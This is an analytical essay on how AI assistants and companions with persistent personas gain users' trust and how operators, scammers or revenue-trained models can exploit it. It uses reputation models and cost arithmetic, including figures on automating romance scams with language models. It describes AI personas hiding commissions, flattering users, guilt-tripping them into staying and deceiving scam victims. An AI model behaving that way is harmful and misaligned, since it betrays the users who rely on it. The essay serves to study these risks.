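# How AI agents with a lasting persona can win and abuse users' trust

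## How an AI persona can gain and abuse trust

Many AI assistants and companions now keep one name, one manner and a record of the user across conversations. People who use one for months may come to treat it as an adviser or a friend, and whoever controls it can use that trust against them. Suppose an assistant called Robin has planned a woman's days for a year. It has booked her dentist, moved her meetings when her son was ill and flagged a gas bill that she had paid twice. When her car fails its inspection, Robin recommends a loan, and she signs the same evening. Her own bank would have lent her the money for less, and Robin does not mention that the company that runs it earns a commission on the loan.

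Robin is a *persona*: the name, character, manner and claimed history that an AI system presents to a user. The persona is *persistent* because it stays the same across conversations and draws on stored facts about the woman. The company that deploys the AI and sets its goals is the *operator*. The woman knows that Robin is software, so the persona is *disclosed*. An AI that passed as a human suitor on a dating site would have a *covert* persona, and evidence about disclosed personas may not hold for covert ones. The woman's sense that Robin likes, understands and pays attention to her is *rapport*.

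*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of trust. *Competence trust* is the belief that an assistant can do what the user asks, and *alignment trust* is the belief that it acts in the user's interest. A year of well-kept appointments is good evidence of competence but almost no evidence of alignment, because the operator had nothing to gain that year from a poor choice of dentist. The loan was the first time her interest and the operator's conflicted. What followed was *trust exploitation*, which means using a person's trust to get something from them that they would refuse if they knew the real aim.

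Some philosophers object that nobody can trust a machine in the full sense, because trust concerns the other party's motives and a machine has none. Manzini and colleagues reply that people experience these relationships as trust even when they know they are dealing with a machine, and that they may also be trusting the people who built it. The objection changes little about exploitation, because the woman can lower her guard whether or not Robin has motives, and the operator, which does have motives, collects the commission.

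### What makes a persona persist

A persona like Robin runs on a language model, a program that learned from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. The model on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so the persona's continuity comes from instructions, training and memory. The instructions are a block of text, usually hidden from the user, that the application places before every conversation to set the persona's name, tone and rules. In training, developers reward the model for answering in a certain character until it does so unprompted. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites research in which assistants showed distinct and stable traits resembling human personality. For memory, the application saves past conversations, or notes on them, and adds the relevant passages to the text that the model reads next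 time. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025) notes that OpenAI added such a feature to ChatGPT in 2024.

The operator can edit each of these separately, so a persona's familiar character is poor evidence that its aims haven't changed. In 2023 an update to Replika, a companion app (a product whose main offer is an ongoing relationship with an AI character), changed the underlying model and added safeguards against erotic role play. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that one user likened the change to a partner being "lobotomized". Replika's users noticed because the character's manner changed. But Robin's operator could add one line about loans to the instructions and leave the name, voice and memory alone, and the woman would have nothing to notice.

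### From first contact to keeping the user

The process behind the loan has six steps: the persona makes contact, it provides useful or warm service, the user shares personal information, the user comes to rely on the persona, the persona makes the harmful request, and it keeps the user afterwards.

At first contact the agent has little or no memory of the user, so trust depends mostly on the persona's character. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* cites earlier research showing that people put more trust in AI agents whose values seem close to their own. Its own experiment found that matching a user's opinions had a substantially stronger effect than matching their personality. An operator that knew a new user's politics could choose the persona's opinions to match. A constant name then makes each later conversation a return to the same character.

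Useful service leads users to trust an agent's competence. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested chatbots that worked advertising into their answers, and its 120 participants tended to trust the chatbot because of its accuracy and helpfulness. Warm service builds rapport. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) found that companion chatbots mirrored users' emotions and consistently affirmed them. Memory lets users credit separate favours to the same persona, and it spares them from explaining themselves again.

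Users also reveal personal information, much of it incidentally and some of it by confiding in the agent. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) gives the example of a request for a quick weeknight dinner, which suggests that the user is a working parent. ScheerPost's *The Next Dark Pattern* (2026) quotes Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI over its decision to run advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote that users had been so candid partly because they "believed they were talking to something that had no ulterior agenda". If the agent has memory, a remark about debt made in March becomes part of a profile and is still available in November. A constant character encourages such disclosures because people confide more readily in something familiar.

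A user who stops checking an assistant's work comes to rely on it. In their chapter on relationships in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Manzini, Gabriel and colleagues expect people to depend on assistants more deeply than on, say, navigation apps, because assistants help with essential tasks in many parts of life. Trust earned on tasks that are easy to check then spreads to tasks that are hard to check. The woman could verify the dentist's appointment by turning up, but she can't verify a loan that way. Manzini and colleagues name managing finances as a task where users may lack the knowledge to challenge a recommendation. Memory also makes it harder to leave, since a rival assistant would start with no record of the user.

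The harmful request then comes in the same voice that has given a year of sound advice. Consumer research suggests that people become more sceptical once they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them, and Erickson infers that advertising presented as ordinary advice could avoid that scepticism. In one of his mock-ups, a chatbot recalls that Pepsi is the user's favourite soft drink and works it into a reply about mental wellness. Memory can help an exploiter choose when to make a request as well as how to word it. Robin's operator has records of the car, her payday and her complaints about the bank. An exploiter also has to work out how long to wait before asking.

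The operator wants her to stay because it has insurance to sell her after the loan. The researcher Beth Barnes (2021) pointed out in *Risks from AI persuasion* that a source can have lasting influence without permanently changing a person's mind, as long as the person keeps trusting it and comes back before the effect wears off. Barnes reported that Replika had used guilt-tripping and game-like rewards to keep customers. Some companion apps respond to a goodbye by pleading with the user to stay. Memory and a character make it harder to leave, because the user would lose a shared past and can feel guilty about abandoning the character. Some Replika users advised others to shut the app down when they were not using it, because their Replika had told them it suffered when left alone.

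Real relationships will not follow this order exactly. A warm persona may get users to confide in it within minutes, long before they rely on it for anything.

### Three sources of exploitation, and two things that resemble it

Robin's case belongs to the best-described source, an operator with interests of its own. Erickson called this the "fake friend dilemma", in which users think a conversational agent is acting in their best interest when it has other goals. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) widened the idea from advertising to four kinds of harm: covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance. In 2024, Manzini and colleagues described a case similar to the loan, an assistant that books holidays like a trusted friend but favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access. *AI and Trust*, on Schneier on Security, predicts more bluntly that people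 will mistake services for friends and that the corporations in control will take advantage of the mistake.

Erickson's 2025 examples do not show how much of this was already happening. He obtained them by prompting GPT-4o, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, to slip products into advice for a user with depressive symptoms. The products included Pepsi, the antidepressant Lexapro and Grey Goose vodka, and he did not claim that ChatGPT produced such answers unprompted. The arrival of advertising in ChatGPT does not show that the dilemma has come true either. Erickson worries about advertisements that a user cannot tell from the advice, and he considers a banner that stands apart from the answer mostly an annoyance.

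A criminal can use a covert persona to make a victim believe in a person who does not exist. Romance scams are the familiar form, and Gabriel and colleagues add impersonation with cloned voices and faked video. The victim then has the ordinary reasons for trusting a person, such as affection, apparent sacrifice and a shared future. A user of Robin who remembers that a company built it has at least one reason for caution that the scam victim lacks.

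A model can also learn to exploit users without anyone intending it. Barnes argued that training on naive customer feedback will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. A model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy is usually called *sycophancy*. If training rewards whatever raises ratings, return visits or sales, it strengthens any habit that raises them, including habits that misuse trust. Suppose Robin's operator never mentioned loans in the instructions and merely trained the model on revenue per user. The "real aim" in the definition would then be revenue per user, and the operator might not know that the model had learned to raise it by misusing trust.

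Honest mistakes can do as much damage as any of these. Gabriel and colleagues recount how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare in November 2022, and a tribunal held the airline to the offer in February 2024. The mistake cost the airline money, which suggests that nobody was exploiting the customer. People can rarely tell from one bad recommendation whether it was a mistake or exploitation, but they may be able to tell from a hundred, because honest mistakes should not consistently favour whoever is paid.

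Legitimate persuasion, unlike exploitation, can still work when everything relevant is disclosed. Robin could have disclosed the commission, shown the bank's cheaper offer alongside the loan and still argued for the loan because it was quicker. An assistant that nags a user to exercise because she asked it to is also persuading her legitimately. The distinction is not always this clear. Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* argues that many worrying techniques of digital influence are neither persuasion nor coercion, and that philosophers have done a poor job of describing what lies between the two. Erickson says that when a chatbot recommends Pepsi to someone who loves it, and Pepsi has paid, it may be technically impossible to tell whether the answer was an advertisement. He thinks this would itself be a reason to keep advertising out of answers altogether.

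### ELIZA and a forecast from 2021

The worry is about as old as chatbots. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a short program that turned a user's sentences back into questions, in its best-known version in the manner of a psychotherapist. He chose that setting, according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), because a therapist can appear to know nothing about a subject without destroying the illusion of understanding. His secretary had watched him build the program and knew that it was a machine. After typing a few sentences to it she asked him, in the account that *Weizenbaum's Secretary* reproduces, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum later wrote of the "enormously exaggerated attributions" that even educated people make to technology they do not understand, a passage that Bonard (2024) quotes in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*

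Writers on ELIZA often conflate two reactions. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) reports that many people believed they were talking with another human, so for them the persona was in effect covert. The secretary knew the persona was a program and wanted privacy with it anyway. Her case is more relevant to assistants like Robin, though it is one anecdote from the person who wrote the program. It also covers only an early part of the sequence, because ELIZA kept no record of her between days and wasn't selling anything.

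Barnes tried in 2021 to describe a system that went further. Her "companion bot" is a persona tailored to one person, who can talk to it as much as they like. There is about a 50% chance that, after some months, the person has an emotional bond with the bot and it influences their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, while someone else controls the opinions it expresses. Her "assistant bot" proves useful by being right about daily matters that the user can check. There is again about a 50% chance that the user comes to expect better advice from it than from human friends on questions they cannot check, lets it filter their news, and becomes locked in to the product. Robin is an assistant bot.

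She put the chance of each at 30%, meaning the chance that it would become technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI capable of long-horizon strategic planning. She gave 15% to a stronger system that could become a person's top source of information even after a warning that it might lie. She called these "very made-up numbers". She also had substantial doubts. Evolution should have left people hard to manipulate, short political messages seem to move few votes, and what people profess right after a conversation may not be what they later act on. She also thought earlier alarms about social media had mostly been overblown. Her one counterpoint was that people trying to persuade others have always lacked personal time with their targets, while a machine has plenty.

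Barnes expected the underlying technology to be well developed in about five years, and companions with long memories are now ordinary consumer products. That does not settle her forecast, because people who install a companion app chose to have one, and their attachment is weak evidence of what half of all people would do.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Theoretical analysis can identify the conditions under which betraying a user is advantageous and the safeguards that would change that, but not how often those conditions occur. Manzini and colleagues describe their own approach as anticipatory and speculative. Comparing the costs of human and machine deception helps show who could afford to attempt it and how many people they could target at once. Because a cheap attempt can still fail to deceive anyone, these comparisons need to be read alongside evidence about victims.

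Experiments on people supply some of that evidence, because they can isolate a cause. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 participants choose a book to receive, and secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, a general shift towards them would have to come from the promotion. The experiment also records what people choose, which matters because *compliance*, doing what the AI asks, can differ from the trust that people report in a questionnaire. But an afternoon with a chatbot is very different from a year with Robin, so Gabriel and colleagues want randomised trials of extended use. Manzini and colleagues add that laboratory studies tend to examine the system apart from the company behind it, which is the party with a motive to abuse users' trust.

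Tests of models can show that a given kind of training or instruction produces exploitative behaviour, and researchers can repeat them thousands of times without hurting anyone. Tests with simulated users don't show whether a real person would have given way. Audits of products and reported cases involve real users and sometimes real losses. But they are poor evidence of how often exploitation happens, because cases come to light through complaints, lawsuits and journalists, and a user who never learns about a hidden commission has nothing to complain about.

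## When building trust in order to betray it pays

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled the logic behind Robin's loan. In the model, a person must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives she does not know. He may be a friend who wants what she wants, or an enemy who gains when she goes wrong. She can't learn which he is from his promises, since either kind would make them, so she has to judge by his conduct. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, or by performing useful services. This gives an enemy a reason to do the same. He tells the truth while little is at stake, then "cashes in" on his reputation by lying once a lie is worth more to him than the credibility he will lose. In the theory, long relationships can also work without a binding contract, because the prospect of future business can keep an adviser honest.

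*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives a numerical example in which a board fills a post for one period at a time. A dull candidate is worth 0.5 to the board in every period. A more capable candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's policy and 0 if he follows his own. The board believes there is a one-in-three chance he is loyal, meaning he prefers the board's policy anyway. If he is disloyal, he gets 3 from holding the post and following his own policy, 2 from holding it and following the board's, and 1 from following his own policy without the post.

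For a single period, the board should appoint the dull candidate, because a one-in-three chance of 1 is worth less than a certain 0.5. Over five periods, it does better to appoint the capable one and keep him for the first four. If he is disloyal, he follows the board's policy for three periods, is equally likely to follow either policy in the fourth, and follows his own in the fifth. If he had followed his own policy at once, he would have got 3, lost the post and got 1 in each of the remaining periods, for a total of 7. By waiting, he can expect 10.

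The board learns nothing about him during the first three periods, because a loyal candidate would have behaved the same way. Even so, on these numbers the board can expect about 4.2 from him over the five periods, against 2.5 from the dull candidate, and Salonen and Wiberg remark that it is lucky not to know his true type. But the stakes in their example are the same in every period. If the fifth decision had concerned the board's pension fund, three good periods would have done little to make up for the loss. A year of dentist's appointments followed by a loan is closer to that case.

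This pattern depends on the board being unsure whether the candidate is loyal. If the board knew he was disloyal, it would expect him to follow his own policy in the last period. He would then have no reputation to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Salonen and Wiberg borrowed their method from *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), which adds a small amount of uncertainty about what a player wants. With enough rounds to play, even a small chance that a player is loyal can make it worthwhile for a disloyal one to act loyal.

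### What a clean record proves

Suppose the woman starts with a probability p that her assistant is loyal, which is her alignment trust expressed as a number. A loyal assistant always serves her well, and a disloyal one does so with probability h on each occasion. After n good turns and no bad ones, Bayes' rule puts the chance of loyalty at

p / (p + (1 − p)hⁿ)

The term hⁿ is the chance that a disloyal assistant would have produced the same clean record. If the assistant is as likely to be loyal as not (p = 0.5) and a disloyal one behaves well nine times in ten (h = 0.9), ten good turns raise the chance of loyalty to 0.74. If a disloyal assistant would have behaved well every time (h = 1), the chance stays at 0.5 however many good turns there are.

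Most of Robin's record is of the second kind, since a bad dentist would have earned the operator nothing. The useful evidence is how often Robin passed up a chance to profit at her expense. Suppose Robin had once recommended her own bank's cheaper loan when a disloyal assistant would have done so only one time in five. That would raise the chance of loyalty from 0.5 to 0.83, more than the ten good turns did. Even so, a patient operator might give up a $30 commission to keep its chance at a $300 one later, so passing up a small profit is weak evidence that Robin would pass up a large one. People may also weigh a record quite differently from the way Bayes' rule prescribes.

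One defence is to start with small matters and raise the stakes slowly. Kreps (2018), in *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, studied a version of the problem in which Alice must repeatedly decide whether to trust Bob without knowing his intentions. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found that in a repeated game of advice the stakes rise over time if the potential conflict of interest is large. But the person receiving advice in their game knows how large the conflict is, and the woman does not. Starting small would protect her from an operator that cheats as soon as it can, but it would not expose one that behaves like Salonen and Wiberg's disloyal candidate, which would welcome the higher stakes.

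The formula also assumes that a loyal assistant never makes mistakes, so that a single bad turn proves disloyalty. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) extended Sobel's model to insiders and market gurus whose private information is unreliable. When a forecast fails, the public cannot tell whether the forecaster lied or was mistaken, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". Benabou and Laroque concluded that where truthfulness is hard to verify, restricting trading by insiders may be necessary. That would remove the motive to lie, which is easier than detecting lies. Erickson's case for keeping advertising out of chatbot answers follows much the same logic.

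Honest mistakes can hide deliberate ones, as some made-up error rates show. Suppose a loyal assistant gives bad financial advice 10% of the time, and a disloyal one 15% because some of its bad advice is deliberate. If a user thinks her assistant is equally likely to be either, one piece of bad advice should lower her estimate that it is loyal only from 0.5 to 0.4, and about seven good ones should restore it. If it is disloyal, she would need roughly 245 recommendations, on average, before the evidence favoured disloyalty by 20 to 1. Few people take that much financial advice in a lifetime. She could do better by looking at who gained from each mistake, but only if she can find out who pays the operator.

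Concern for reputation can even make a loyal adviser less useful. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) describes an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but whom the decision maker suspects of favouring one side. If she cares enough about not looking biased, she will give the advice that looks unbiased whatever she knows, and the decision maker will learn nothing from it. Suppose Robin's operator earned a commission on the cheapest loan on the market. An operator anxious to seem impartial might have Robin recommend a more expensive loan, and the woman would end up paying more.

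### What the operator stands to lose

Suppose the woman pays a monthly fee of r dollars for Robin. The operator values next month's money at a fraction δ of this month's, partly because she may cancel for reasons of her own. A single dishonest recommendation brings the operator a gain g. She notices it with probability q, and if she does, she leaves from the following month. The fees at risk are δr + δ²r + δ³r and so on, which add up to δr/(1 − δ). Betrayal therefore pays when

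g > qδr / (1 − δ)

With a fee of $20 and a δ of 0.98, her future fees are worth $980 to the operator today. If she is certain to notice, only a gain above $980 makes the bad loan worthwhile. If she has a one in ten chance of noticing, a gain above $98 is enough. With a commission of $300, the operator profits from betraying her only if her chance of noticing is below about 31%. To notice, she would have to compare the loan with her bank's offer and learn about the commission, which is more checking than most people do after signing.

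The threshold depends heavily on how long the relationship is likely to last. If δ is 0.9, which would suit an app that most users abandon within a year, her future fees are worth only $180, and with a one-in-ten chance of detection the threshold falls to $18. A company that expects to close next month has almost no future fees to lose, so reputation is a weak safeguard in failing companies, which also need the commission most.

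The calculation leaves out refunds, fines, legal duties of loyalty and the cost of producing the deception. It assumes that she tells nobody else and that the chance of detection is fixed, although people are more likely to notice a large loss than a small one. It also counts only the operator's gain, which can be much smaller than the harm. If the loan costs her $900 more than the bank's and earns the operator $300, betrayal can pay for the operator even though it leaves the two of them $600 worse off in total.

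The threshold would be the same if, instead of betraying users once, the operator had an equally profitable chance every month and took it every time. The operator would collect more, but each betrayal would risk exposure again. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure each time, it would have only a 28% chance of getting through a year unnoticed. Risk builds up similarly in *Le Bureau des Légendes*, an economic model of double agents. A double agent lasts only while both agencies believe the relationship is worth continuing, and in the model the relationship always collapses. Robin also has two masters, but only one of them is being deceived, so it could last a good deal longer.

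A romance scammer who works through a covert persona earns nothing from honest conversation, so r is zero. He delays the betrayal only because the victim may hand over more later. The formula is therefore better suited to a disclosed assistant with paying subscribers, and its thresholds are no reassurance about covert personas.

### Known brands and disposable names

A persona that keeps its name accumulates trust that the operator can exploit, but the name also lets a cheated user warn others which persona to avoid. Suppose that Robin is a well-known brand and that every customer who notices a betrayal causes ten others to leave with her. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the threshold above which a betrayal is profitable rises from $98 to $1,078, so the $300 commission is no longer worth taking.

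Suppose instead that the operator is anonymous and can drop the name Robin, launch the same software under another name and find a replacement customer within three months. If caught, it would lose only three months' fees, worth about $58. With the same chance of detection, any gain above $6 would make the betrayal profitable. If it could replace the customer immediately and at no cost, any gain would be enough.

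*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses what happens when anyone can escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. It retells a press report about a woman who won sympathy in an online support group by claiming to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the group found her out, she moved to one for survivors of sexual abuse, which also banished her, and then to another, and was last heard from claiming to be dying of AIDS.

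In their model, strangers are paired at random each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. Everyone can see each name's record. If names are permanent, players can welcome newcomers and punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. If new names are free, this arrangement fails because a cheat can take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer.

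Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by putting up with bad treatment from established players for a while. A cheat who changes his name then has to go through this again. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, which is wasteful, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. If a tenth of the players leave and are replaced each round, the average payoff is about 0.95 instead of 1.

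This result is a reason to treat a new assistant persona with suspicion, even though most new personas may be honest. An operator could pay its dues by serving customers below cost for several months, and Friedman and Resnick cite earlier work that describes low prices as an investment in reputation. But an exploiter would also use a free trial to attract victims, so the trial is reassuring only if the operator loses more on it than it could gain by cheating and starting again.

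A fee for registering each new name would make starting again more expensive, but Friedman and Resnick pointed out that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would also shut out poorer honest participants. They preferred a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. An intermediary checks who each applicant is and certifies one name per person for a given setting, such as a family of support groups. Cryptography keeps the intermediary from learning which name it has certified. They compared this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never sees. A participant could still use an ordinary name, but others would have reason to distrust anyone who did.

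A stable pseudonym can thus support some accountability. Moore (2018), in *Anonymity, Pseudonymity, and Deliberation*, draws the same distinction in political discussion, between identities that people can create and discard at will and pseudonyms that stay fixed in one setting. He argues that a fixed pseudonym lets participants hold one another to account there for what they have said.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, extend the argument to AI agents that run for a long time and remember past interactions. They want such agents to be "addressable", meaning that others can identify them, communicate with them and impose consequences on them. They draw on maritime law. Because a ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay for the harm it caused. They suggest a court might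 likewise seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

The ship works as security because it is valuable and its owner cannot quickly replace it. Robin's name may be valuable, but the software behind it is easy to copy. A persona can make its operator accountable only if users can find out who the operator is and the operator stands to lose something it cannot easily replace. A register that allowed each operator one persona for financial advice would help with both. But Friedman and Resnick's scheme assumes that each person has one true identity, and an operator can set up a second company far more easily than a person can acquire a second identity. Leibo and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents whose owners are dead or untraceable. Robin's operator is a known company, so the woman would do better to pursue the company than the persona.

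### Many copies and sudden changes

Sobel's adviser talks to one listener, but Robin may be talking to a million subscribers at the same time. Suppose that any subscriber who notices a bad loan tells all the others, and every subscriber leaves. Cheating one subscriber for $300 then puts $980 million of future fees at risk, and with a one-in-ten chance of detection the expected loss is $98 million. Cheating all of them on the same day would bring in $300 million and almost certainly lose the $980 million. Neither is profitable, but the second comes much closer, because the operator can lose its reputation only once however many people it cheats. Customers rarely all leave, though, and if fewer than about 30% of them would, cheating everyone is profitable.

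If news of cheating spreads poorly, the operator can do better by cheating only the people who are unlikely to notice. Robin's memory can identify them because it records who compares prices and who signs the same evening. Robin's good reputation among other customers would then be a poor guide to how it will treat this woman. Having many users can also make cheating easier to detect. A million subscribers might together receive in a day the 245 recommendations that one person never would, and anyone able to collect them could check whether the mistakes favour whoever pays. At present, the operator usually holds those records.

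The idea of a fixed type, loyal or disloyal, also fits AI badly. *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020), like several earlier models, divides advisers into an honest type who never lies and an opportunist who has no aversion to lying. The same language model could be the first type under one operator's instructions and the second under another's. An AI can also exploit users without a plan. A model that has learned to misuse trust because its training rewarded revenue may do so over a $5 purchase as readily as over a loan. Its h would be well below 1, and users could detect it from its early record sooner than they could detect a patient operator, so a long clean record is better evidence against careless training than against deliberate betrayal.

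Updates reduce the value of a record even more. The Bayesian formula counts good turns as if the same adviser had done them all, but those from before an update are evidence only of what the assistant was like then. Suppose that each month there is a 2% chance that new instructions, a new model or a new owner will make a loyal assistant disloyal. Even if the woman were certain in January that Robin was loyal, by the following January she should put the probability at only about 78%, unless she has learned something in the meantime. People can become disloyal too, but they seldom do so overnight with no change in manner.

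The operator could also sell Robin, along with its name, its memory and the trust of its subscribers. Friedman and Resnick cite the economist Steven Tadelis, whose work on markets for names found that the chance to sell a good name can keep its owner honest until the end. The sale price rewards the seller for years of good service. The buyer must then decide whether to protect Robin's good name or exploit it, and the woman may never learn that Robin has a new owner.

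## What deception costs people and machines

Robin's operator came out ahead on a $300 commission when there was a one-in-ten chance that the woman would notice, but that calculation left out the burdens of carrying out the deception. A person who deceives someone usually has to spend hours on the victim, keep a false story straight, live with having lied, avoid looking guilty, rely on accomplices to keep quiet and risk punishment. The claim that these burdens are light for machines has to be judged separately for each of the six, and it holds much better for some than for others.

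### Labour

The best evidence on how much labour deception takes comes from romance-baiting scams, in which a criminal uses a covert persona to court or befriend a stranger by text for weeks, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports interviews with 145 scam insiders in Southeast Asia, held between 2022 and 2025. Of the 145, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff contacted victims and built trust, while the other 13% took the money, laundered it and ran the technology. About 260 people were thus typing conversations from a playbook, which a language model could in principle do.

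Syndicates had already begun to use language models to deceive victims. From late 2024 the interviewers asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they spoke to reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, and used ChatGPT to rewrite their own drafts in the style of, say, an upper-class professional, or to translate messages into languages they did not speak. A minority described trials in which one worker used generated replies to talk with several victims at once.

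But no insider reported a syndicate that had automated the whole trust-building stage. This finding deserves as much weight as the 34 out of 34. Both come from people whom the researchers reached through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so neither describes every syndicate. The main reason insiders gave was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model, but there are no financial accounts to confirm this.

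Some arithmetic shows how both findings can be true. Providers usually charge for a model by the *token*, a fragment of a word, and charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. Suppose reading costs $2 per million tokens and writing costs $10. Before each reply, the model has to read its instructions, the persona's life story and some record of the conversation, which might come to 8,000 tokens. It then writes 40 tokens. If it sends one victim 700 replies in a week, it reads 5.6 million tokens for $11.20 and writes 28,000 for 28 cents. The week costs about $11.50, nearly all of it for rereading.

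A person who sent one reply a minute would need 11 hours and 40 minutes for the same work. At $15 an hour that comes to $175, about fifteen times the price of the model. The worker would match the model's price at 98 cents an hour. If a syndicate spends $50 a week on feeding, housing and guarding a captive and makes him work 90 hours, he costs it 56 cents an hour, which makes him cheaper than the model. The $50 is a guess at the syndicate's spending and doesn't account for what the captive suffers. The true figure could be lower, because compounds recover money through inflated charges, including, by one insider's account, a bill for "breathing seaside air".

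The result is very sensitive to how much the model reads.

| What the model reads before each reply | Cost of 700 replies | Hourly cost of a worker at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | $3.08 | $0.26 |
| 8,000 tokens | $11.48 | $0.98 |
| 8,000 tokens, 7,500 of them at a 90% discount | $2.03 | $0.17 |
| 100,000 tokens | $140.28 | $12.02 |

The discount in the third row comes from *caching*. A provider keeps text that the model has recently processed and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. It keeps the text only for a limited time, so the operator may pay full price when a victim answers every few hours. The last row is for an operator who gives the model the full conversation. If the victim writes as much as the model does, 100,000 tokens hold less than two weeks of it. A syndicate that wants to undercut captive labour therefore has to summarise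 the conversation, use caching or find a cheaper model.

Both automated and human scams have other costs. An automated scammer needs engineers, and it may call the model several times for each message it sends. A scam compound needs buildings, guards and protection from the local authorities, and the police can raid it. AI also makes human scammers cheaper, so it can delay the replacement of captive workers. If drafts from ChatGPT halve the time a worker needs for each reply, the worker can cost up to $1.97 an hour, leaving aside the price of the drafts, before full automation at $11.48 becomes cheaper.

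Gressel and colleagues expected falling prices and pressure on the compounds to favour machines over captive labour. Their interviews ended in 2025, so they cannot show whether this has happened since. A more recent impression comes from the summary of a podcast by the writer Patrick McKenzie, *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, which claims that sophisticated cons are now cheap enough to run on ordinary people. His guest had written about a con aimed at programmers. A plausible company interviews the target several times, then asks them to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the "sign in with email" step gives the attacker the account that controls all the others. Within days after he wrote about it, a version had hit at least five people who work on the programming language Rust. This is little evidence about captive labour, because few captives could interview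 a programmer convincingly. Without a model, the con would need a skilled professional, and a model costs much less than a professional's wage in every row of the table.

Robin already talks to the woman all day, and she pays for those conversations. Adding a 40-token instruction about loans would cost Robin's operator less than six cents over a week of 700 replies.

### Keeping a false story straight

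A liar has to remember what he has said and to whom, which is hard for a scammer with dozens of victims. Long before they had language models, the compounds dealt with this by giving workers scripts and choosing cover stories that needed little upkeep. One survivor told Gressel and colleagues that she had played a successful woman in the beauty industry, a trade her managers had picked because most men would not ask about the details. Preparation also makes lies slightly harder to tell from truths, according to *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined 24 experimental comparisons of speakers who had time to plan with speakers who did not. The paper also points out that some everyday lies follow a script and take less effort than a scrupulously accurate answer.

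Software can supply an AI agent with its persona's story before every reply. Gressel and colleagues built an agent for a seven-day experiment. Each morning, software assembled a text containing the persona's life story, the day's agenda, a summary of every earlier day and the last 20 messages, then added new messages as they arrived. Using summaries saves money but loses details. The agent sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time. Participants readily accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today".

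So a machine can keep its story more consistent by using more tokens, and a covert persona may not need to be very consistent, since people forget things too. A victim might be less forgiving in the sixth month, when it is harder to explain why a lover still can't remember her name. People would probably forgive a disclosed assistant less, because they expect software to keep records. But Robin has hardly any false story to maintain, since it only needs to leave out the commission, which takes no memory.

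### Guilt and strain

Many people will give up money to avoid telling a lie. Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, tested this with pairs of strangers. The sender knew how two options would divide a sum of money between the pair. The other person knew nothing about the sums and had to choose an option after reading one message from the sender about which would earn the reader more. When a successful lie would gain the sender $1 and cost the other person $1, 36% of senders lied. The share fell to 17% when the lie would gain the sender $1 and cost the other person $10, and rose to 52% when both amounts were $10. Gneezy also let other participants choose the division themselves, with no message involved. When the gain and loss were both $10, 90% of them took the larger sum, compared with the 52% of senders who lied to get it.

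In a simpler design, a participant rolls a die in private and receives more money the higher the number he reports. Researchers can't prove that any one person lied, but they can tell that some people in a group did if it reports too many sixes. In an early version by Fischbacher and Heusi (2008), about 20% of participants lied as much as they could and 39% were honest. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 papers that used this design or a similar one, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On a six-sided die, reports would average 3.5 if everyone were honest and 6 if everyone lied as much as possible. The overall result corresponds to an average of about 4.1, so participants passed up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. They didn't lie more when the maximum gain rose from a few cents to $50, or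 after as many as 60 rounds. When people reported repeated coin tosses, fewer than one in 20 claimed to have won every time.

Abeler and colleagues concluded that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest. Only the desire to be honest is much like guilt. The desire to be seen as honest is a concern for reputation, and it seems to influence people even when nobody can check whether they are lying.

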